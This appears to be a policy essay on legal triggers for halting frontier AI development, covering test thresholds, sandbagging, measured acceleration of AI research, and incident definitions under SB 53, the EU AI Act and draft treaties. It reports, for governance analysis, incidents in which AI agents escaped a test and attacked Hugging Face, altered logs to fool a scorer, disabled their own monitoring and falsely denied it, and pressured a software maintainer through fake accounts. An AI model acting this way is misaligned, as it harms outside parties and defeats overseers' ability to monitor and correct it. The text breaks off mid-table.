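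The early-warning threshold should be far enough below the red line to leave room for the largest jump likely between one test and the next. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-5 managed tasks of about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If a law had set the early-warning threshold at 7 hours and the red line at 11, Claude Opus 4.6 would have crossed both at once.

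Testing a model at several points during training, instead of once at the end, could help a developer notice a large jump in capabilities before the model is finished. The threshold would still need a wide margin, since some capabilities appear only after someone gives the model better tools or instructions.

### From a test score to a legal finding

An authority has to decide whether a developer must stop, even when the test score is uncertain. Suppose a law halts any model that can complete at least half of a class of hacking tasks, and a model completes 45 out of 100. By the usual statistical estimate, its true success rate is probably between 35% and 55%. The developer would argue that the model was below the threshold, and the authority would argue that it might well have reached it. With 400 tasks and the same 45% score, the range narrows to about 40% to 50%, which still leaves room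 for dispute.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Whether it counts as able to do the task therefore depends mostly on how many attempts the law allows. A well-funded attacker would make many attempts, so a law meant to prevent attacks should probably allow many too.

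A workable statute would therefore have to specify the model version, its tools, the number of attempts and who runs the test. It would also need a rule for uncertain results. Under a precautionary rule, the authority might order a halt whenever the upper end of the range reached the threshold. Work on the model with 45 successes out of 100 would then have to stop, although it might be safe to resume once a larger test gave a clearer result.

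Developers also have an incentive to make their models look weak in tests. They normally want high scores for advertising, but a score that triggers a halt costs them money. They could give the model poor instructions, leave out helpful tools or end the test early, and outsiders might not notice. IDAIS therefore calls for audits by third parties with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims.

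METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest how an outside body could examine such evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that it generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a February report on the risks of automated research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. METR could only publish its objections, whereas an oversight body could refuse to accept the report until Anthropic had answered them.

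### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging, a capability test will understate what it can do. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 by having another model grade transcripts and a researcher check the suspicious ones. The company found no explicit case but acknowledged that it could easily have missed subtle sandbagging that the model did not put into words.

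The invented figures used earlier for false alarms can illustrate the effect on a legal trigger. In that example, a test catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models among 2,000. If half of those 18 recognise the test and hide their abilities, it catches only 9 and misses 11 instead of 2. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from about 0.1% to about 0.6%. That is still below the 2% at which a halt was justified, so the authority would continue to clear models that pass, but it would clear more than five times as many dangerous ones.

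High and low scores should carry different legal weight. A model cannot fake success at a difficult hacking task, so a high score is good evidence of ability. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have performed below its ability. Tests of a model's intentions provide even weaker evidence, because a model that can detect testing may behave well only during the test.

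Testers can partly address this problem by comparing scores from different stages of training and investigating a sharp drop, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. A law could treat an unexplained drop as a warning sign in itself. Testers can also retrain a copy of the model to do its best on the dangerous task, and examine records of real use, in which the model had less reason to suspect a test. IDAIS accepts that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so it wants a full safety case above the early-warning threshold. But a safety case based mostly on the same tests would have the same weakness.

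### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The speed of AI research could also serve as a trigger. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and makes compute caps and capability thresholds go out of date sooner, even if it is not harmful in itself. A sharp acceleration would therefore be a warning sign even if every existing model passed its tests.

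Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it as two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

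Some obvious measures of research speed are misleading. AI can produce far more code without a matching increase in progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing speeds up the other half, even instant coding can only double output, a limit raised in discussion of a model by METR's Thomas Kwa. Staff surveys have other problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what Anthropic had asked its employees and how long they had spent answering. "Four times more productive" could refer to the amount of work finished or to its value, and AI may mainly help with tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

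Anthropic's threshold avoids some of this by measuring the result, the overall rate of progress, but that rate responds late. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, shows why with a rough calculation. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms normally account for half of the growth and compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of about two to three.

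Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Under the simple assumption that the two matter equally,

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers' work is currently sped up about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

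On these figures, AI would make researchers several times faster before the overall pace of progress doubled. A trigger based on researchers' productivity would give an earlier warning, but an authority would have to rely on the surveys and code counts that METR and others distrust.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed public attempt so far to measure this acceleration at an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

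METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

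The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced it to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An authority that saw only public releases might therefore miss part of the acceleration.

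METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This is a serious problem for compute triggers, because an authority that tracked only the size of training runs would have seen nothing unusual.

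The public cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic gave as its reason that the information could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern if the aim is to slow the race. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

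METR's independence and access had other limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. An oversight body with a legal right to the data would not face that risk and could read the redacted evidence in confidence.

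The legal threshold and the standard of proof would largely determine whether these findings triggered a halt. If the threshold were a doubling, an estimate of 1.9 would fall just short, although METR's overall judgement of "around twice" might meet it. If the threshold were 1.5, METR's entire confidence interval would meet it, but a developer could still cite the figure of 1.4 for all companies. A lower threshold with a clear method for calculating the rate would leave less room for dispute. The law would also have to specify the baseline, because METR warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

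### Anthropic's threshold and the use of forecasts

Anthropic's accounts of the threshold changed over about three months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

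METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters very little in a risk assessment, but under a law with an automatic halt it could decide whether a company had to stop work, which would give the company a strong incentive to round down.

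By early November, Anthropic's share prospectus stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic published a safety report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model on 9 November. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus to announce that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both documents can be correct, since the safety report is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

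With a trigger based on forecasts, an expected doubling of speed could justify a halt while there is still time for it to help. METR's estimate of observed speed needed about a year of data, and by then Anthropic had already gained an extra year of progress. If progress keeps accelerating, an authority that waits for similar confirmation will fall further behind.

Forecasts are harder to check than observations, and the developer has most of the information needed to make them. Anthropic announced its finding under a policy that did not oblige it to halt, since the policy's delays also depend on what competitors are doing. A company facing an automatic 90-day halt might forecast a speed-up of 1.9 and be able to defend the figure. An oversight body could reduce this problem by making its own forecast from the unredacted data. It could also require regular forecasts from developers and later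 compare them with the results, so that a company whose forecasts were always too low would lose credibility.

### Amodei's proposed speed limits

Amodei includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one, even if no one had found it dangerous. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. In a voluntary experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

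This is a small conditional halt with an unusually simple trigger, the completion of a training run. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous or calculate how much research has accelerated. The wait would also matter more as progress became faster. A 14-day pause adds at most about 8% to the cycle if a new generation takes six months, but could add almost 50% if it takes one month. With a 90-day wait, no more than about four generations a year could each contribute to the next, however fast the research became.

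In practice the delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The wording of Anthropic's promise also leaves room for a developer to describe a model as unfinished, or to decide that a modest upgrade does not advance the frontier. Work on making a model more reliable can also make it more capable, so it would be hard to determine which research is "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models. A law would need to define when training ends and provide some way of checking what a model does inside the company.

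Critics who want a full stop think the proposal is far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Häggström makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days. The legal version would add 360 to 540 days, but Häggström and others think the problems to be solved in that time may take far longer.

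Amodei accepts that the 14-day wait is only a "first small step" but still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely if they slow down enough. On this view, an advantage of a waiting period is that a company could adopt it without giving up much of its lead. But a company is unlikely to choose a wait long enough to let its rivals catch up, which limits what a voluntary wait can achieve.

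Others object to Amodei's role in setting the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. The company's financial interests give this concern some support. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. A legislature could adopt the waiting period but set its length independently. Two weeks may be too short for outside evaluators to test a new model thoroughly. A period of 60 to 90 days would give them a better chance to find problems before the model began work on its successor.

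## Loss-of-control incidents as triggers

Thresholds for computing power, capabilities and research speed let an authority act before anything has gone wrong. A law can also use an event as its trigger, as the invented clause does with loss of control, so that nobody has to forecast the event. But inspectors may disagree about whether an incident was a loss of control or a badly configured test, and a developer facing a halt will argue that it was a badly configured test. Several incidents in 2026 show how far the existing legal definitions would have helped.

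### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools and take many steps on their own) escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish without human direction.

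OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave one another messages in shared internal software.

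Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

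OpenAI's report describes signs of trouble going back to May:

- **26 May:** Agents in training reach the internet through the shared software. Around the same time, an internal team notices instances of disallowed internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that they do not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the shared software. OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July.
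- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data and code.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an unknown attacker has breached its systems.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It stops the tests and tells Hugging Face.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved.

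### What two inspectors could agree on

Loss of control can involve unauthorised action, spread beyond the developer's systems, harm, concealment and resistance to correction. Inspectors can check some of these much more reliably than others.

An inspector can identify an unauthorised action by comparing the activity log with the instructions. Each ExploitGym agent was instructed to exploit one specific flaw, so attacking another company was plainly outside its instructions. The agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Spread beyond the developer's systems is also fairly easy to establish, because it leaves traces in both the victim's and the developer's logs. Inspectors can measure actual harm in much the same way, but potential harm is a forecast, and they can disagree about it indefinitely.

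Concealment is harder to judge because it depends on the intended target. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of the technique. The alterations were meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly expected to read those transcripts. The agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people.

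A trigger based on resistance to correction could miss incidents that the developer hasn't noticed. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it understood what was happening, and some agents that lost their access to Hugging Face waited. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI never lost control, since it could have stopped the agents at any time. But it didn't know that it needed to. The agents were active outside their permitted environment for 12 days, from 8 to 20 July. A definition that asks only whether the operators were able to stop a system would reward a developer for not monitoring its systems. A time limit would be clearer. For example, the law could treat unauthorised activity that lasts more than 24 hours as a loss of control, whether or not anyone noticed it.

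Inspectors are likely to differ on motive and concealment, as OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues did when they investigated the incident. Both largely agree on when the agents acted and which systems they reached. OpenAI describes agents trying to find the solutions to their tasks online, while Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI also states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. These statements may concern different logs, but an inspector's finding on deception could depend on which account they relied on.

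The volume of evidence made this worse, because the investigators had AI agents read most of it. The agents ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What existing laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

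1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

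A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The first three categories therefore require actual harm, and only the deception category can apply without it. The statute does not define loss of control. A model that copied itself onto thousands of computers would not meet the third category unless someone was hurt. Legislators chose to require harm. A California Assembly analysis of the bill's amendments lists a change that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

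California law defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. The whistleblower rules in Labor Code section 1107 count property damage from stolen or altered weights, but SB 53's reporting rules do not. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), New York and Illinois use the same definition as the reporting rules.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" (European Commission draft guidance, 2025) one of four outcomes (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*). Under Article 3(49), these are death or serious harm to a person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include deceiving the developer. It sets no minimum sum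 for property damage, so the EU definition covers much smaller losses than California's.

Article 55 applies this definition to the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also sets reporting deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights to an outside system. A developer might argue that the code cannot widen the Act's definition, so a breach that causes none of the four outcomes is not a serious incident.

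A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, went further. As introduced in July 2026, it had four kinds of reportable incident, three of which required no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, takes "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, but the institute still wanted Congress to define the term to rule out any other reading.

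### How the definitions apply to three cases

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office told legislators that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena were less certain. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to elicit that deception. The hardest requirement to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The findings that Wijk and colleagues published 16 days after the hearing strengthened the evidence of deception but did not help settle the question about risk.

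The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that July. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the SB 53 category does not cover it, because the model deceived an outsider and the category includes only deception of the developer. The model also had not escaped, because the test had internet access.

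In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The false denial case fits the deception category in SB 53 better than the Hugging Face attack does, although it affected nobody outside OpenAI. A lawyer could still object that the agent lied about weakening the monitoring, not in order to weaken it.

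| Definition | Hugging Face attack | UK institute's test | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable | No | Possibly, where the agent lied |
| EU AI Act | Only if the damage counts as serious harm to property | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, as a cyberattack | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably, as loss of control | Unclear | Probably, where the agent lied |

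The legal definition would also have affected when the duty to report began. If the law had counted escape without harm, the duty to report the Hugging Face case could have begun on 26 May, when the internal team noticed disallowed internet access. If the law had required harm to an outsider, the duty could not have begun before 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July. Under either definition, an authority would at first have relied on OpenAI's own records. It would have depended much less on the developer's account in the case of the UK test, because a government body held the evidence.

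Developers may report more than the wording requires. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a report to the European Commission about a dormant website that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to pass messages. It is hard to see which of the four outcomes this led to. Reporting is less risky for a company because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A report that automatically led to a halt would harm the developer far more and give it a reason to read the definition narrowly.

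### When a test affects the outside world

Developers may test whether a model will lie or try to escape. If they had to halt every time a test elicited such behaviour, they would run fewer tests. That is a good reason for the exemption in SB 53, which, according to METR's guide to the rules, covers tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. However, the Hugging Face attack and the UK case also began as tests, and both affected people who had not agreed to take part. The law could exempt behaviour whose effects stay within the systems set aside for a test and treat anything that goes further as an incident.

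The UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This weakens the argument a developer might make that the model thought everything was simulated. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had improved.

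OpenAI argues that test conditions exaggerate the danger to customers. In its later experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is a good reason to let customers keep using a model while internal testing stops. It is less reassuring about work inside the company, where developers run their most capable models and may use fewer safeguards, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

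### Persistence and intent

OpenAI trained the main model in the Hugging Face incident to be highly persistent. It attributes the attack to an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The evidence supports much of this explanation. Only 22% of the tasks had never been solved, but they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. An agent that tries everything it can think of will eventually try something forbidden, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone.

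But at least one agent recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Persistence may explain why the agents looked for another way in, but not why almost none of them considered reporting what the others were doing.

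A legal definition does not have to settle whether this amounts to intent, because Hugging Face's data was just as exposed whether the agents were malicious or only persistent. Arnold and Llerena argue that deception and loss of control should each be enough to require a report, but that a report should not depend on either, because proving them is difficult and often requires the information the report is meant to supply. Intent matters more for deciding when a halt can end, because a developer can remove impossible tasks from a test quite quickly but would probably need much longer to correct a general willingness to ignore limits.

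### Many small incidents and near misses

Before July, each warning that OpenAI's staff noticed looked minor on its own. Agents left notes for one another, reached the internet without permission and set off a security alert. A legal trigger that requires one large incident would have missed these warnings. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth.

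An authority could set a trigger at, for example, three unauthorised actions by the same model within 90 days, but it would need a rule for counting them. KQED reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions during the attack. These could count as more than 17,000 incidents, as 700 (one for each agent) or as one. Counting by cause seems most sensible, since hundreds of copies of a model that exploit the same weakness reveal one problem. A developer could also keep its count low by monitoring less, so the law would have to require a minimum level of monitoring.

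Near misses raise a similar issue, because low damage may be due to luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attack by then. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI's own safeguards did not end the intrusion. The incident is one reason Amodei fears a more capable swarm, and he thinks every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

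Aviation regulators handle near misses by making it safe to report them. As the Canary Institute describes it, people who promptly report a near miss almost always avoid discipline, and a separate agency with power to demand evidence investigates crashes. An AI law could likewise require reports of all near misses and reserve halts for a smaller group. The two duties might read as follows:

> A developer must report any case in which an AI system exceeds its written permissions and affects people, affects computer systems not set aside for its task, or weakens the monitoring of its own activity. If such conduct by one model continues for more than 24 hours, whether or not anyone has noticed, the developer must halt that model.

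Under this wording, OpenAI would have had to report the internet access of 26 May. It would also have had to halt the model by the evening of 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator control of the shared software and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The UK test and both monitoring cases would have required reports, and whether a halt was also required would have depended on how long the conduct lasted. Some halts would be false alarms, because agents often exceed their permissions in harmless ways. Developers would also be tempted to write very broad permissions, so the law should not let them authorise an agent to enter other people's systems without their consent.

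### A fault to fix or a reason to halt

OpenAI is treating the incident mainly as a set of faults to correct. It is isolating its tests more strictly, monitoring agents' reasoning during training and changing how it trains them. It calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Engineers in other industries learn from failures in much the same way, and stopping all work after each one would be costly. California's emergency services office takes a similar view of reporting, and told Mission Local that legislators did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

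Others think the incident calls for more than repairs. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the three outside investigators, describes it as a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI's own review offers some evidence that training was part of the problem. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on, and were sometimes rewarded for it. If training strengthens the behaviour, better containment will not remove it.

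The events of early July are evidence against relying on repairs alone. OpenAI found the compromised software on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet by another route. Those leading the response had not yet grasped how much the agents were communicating, so they had repaired the software without understanding why the agents kept attacking it. A rule that kept the model halted until OpenAI had explained the agents' behaviour would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

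This argument supports halting one model, and perhaps others trained the same way. It gives less reason to halt all frontier development, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI has accepted narrow halts in practice. It shut down the model in July and later paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI itself chose when to stop in both cases, and the July shutdown came almost a month after its staff first advised that the test could continue.

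## What must stop, and who decides, under proposed agreements

OpenAI chose the scope of its own halts in 2026. An international agreement would have to settle in advance which work stops and who can order the halt. The drafts published since 2023 differ widely on both. Some would stop one model and closely related models until the developer has dealt with the problem, while others would stop almost all frontier training for decades.

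### Five things a halt could stop

The narrowest halt covers a single training run. The developer saves the partly trained model and uses the chips for something else. This is enough if the problem is limited to that run, but if it comes from a training method the developer uses elsewhere, its next model may have the same fault.

A halt to all training above a certain size also covers the developer's next model and its rivals' models. Companies could still sell their existing models, train small ones and look for better algorithms. Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit.

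Halting release keeps a model away from customers, which reduces the risk that somebody will use it to build a weapon. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the developer could still train the model and use it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a ban on release would not have stopped them.

To stop that kind of work, an agreement would have to cover use inside the company as well. It would need an exception for safety testing, because researchers can't learn much about why a model misbehaved without running it. A developer might then describe ordinary work as testing, so the exception would have to limit who may run the model and on which computers.

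Of the activities these agreements would stop, research is the broadest and the hardest to define. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict research into better methods for creating frontier models, training methods designed for consumer hardware, advances in making AI chips, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. Some of this research needs only a few people and a whiteboard. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would stop developers from publishing research related to a dangerous model but is more tentative about stopping the research itself.

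| What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|
| One training run | Other runs, existing models, all research |
| All training above a size | Existing models, smaller runs, research into algorithms |
| Release to the public | Training and all use inside the company |
| Use inside the company | Training, unless the halt covers it too; permitted safety tests |
| Specified research | Existing models and research outside the definition |

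### MIRI's standing limit

MIRI's draft treaty would ban large-scale training from the first day, without waiting for a warning sign. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, its drafters describe the text as illustrative and admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The training rules, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, divide runs by size:

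- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** No state may conduct such a run or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A limit ten times lower applies to post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. Without this second limit, a company could keep improving a large model that it already had.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** The state must report the run in advance to an international agency, ISIA, and hand over the training code. ISIA's staff get supervised access to the data and may refuse the run if that access is inadequate. If ISIA does not respond within 30 days, the run has approval. ISIA can extend this period as often as it likes, although a state can appeal against excessive delay.
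- **Below 10²² FLOP:** Anyone may train without approval.

Article IV also contains two conditional halts, the first of which covers legal training runs. ISIA can ask for saved copies of a model during training, and if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the work safe. The order can apply to a class of training runs, so a discovery at one company could stop similar work at others. The draft does not define "worrisome", and Article IV provides no appeal against a pause order.

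The second conditional halt applies when a state discovers a run above the limit. The state must report the run to ISIA and halt it if it is still going, and the run may resume only with ISIA's approval. The size of the run triggers the halt, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, which avoids most of the arguments about test scores and motives. However, the duty begins only when the state discovers the run, so a government could avoid it by not looking. Article IV also sets no deadline for the report.

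Exceptions need a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council. They could allow larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that ISIA's director-general considers safe. In the related proposal by Scher and colleagues, the council's initial members are the United States and China. With only two members, a two-thirds vote requires both, so either could veto any exception. Scher and colleagues expect the council to expand, but the two countries might be reluctant to admit a third with an equal vote, because any two members could then outvote the other.

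### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would allow frontier training until an authority finds it too dangerous. Above a compute threshold, it would require audits of the model and of the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* includes loss of control among those risks.

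The design depends on the institutes' judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can do little to support it. Small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and the UK institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss a concern raised by the researcher Righetti that a high score may not persuade a government to act, because a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would persuade a government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI help. Such a trial would be much more convincing than a quiz, but it would take longer and might not produce a result until the capability already existed.

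The institutes might also disagree. Scholefield and colleagues list seven places that had such bodies by early 2025: the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China was not on the list. Suppose that each of the seven institutes would vote to pause 90% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of safe ones, the same error rates as in the earlier example of false alarms. If their errors were independent, the voting rule would make a large difference:

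| Votes needed for a pause | Dangerous models paused | Safe models paused |
|---|---|---|
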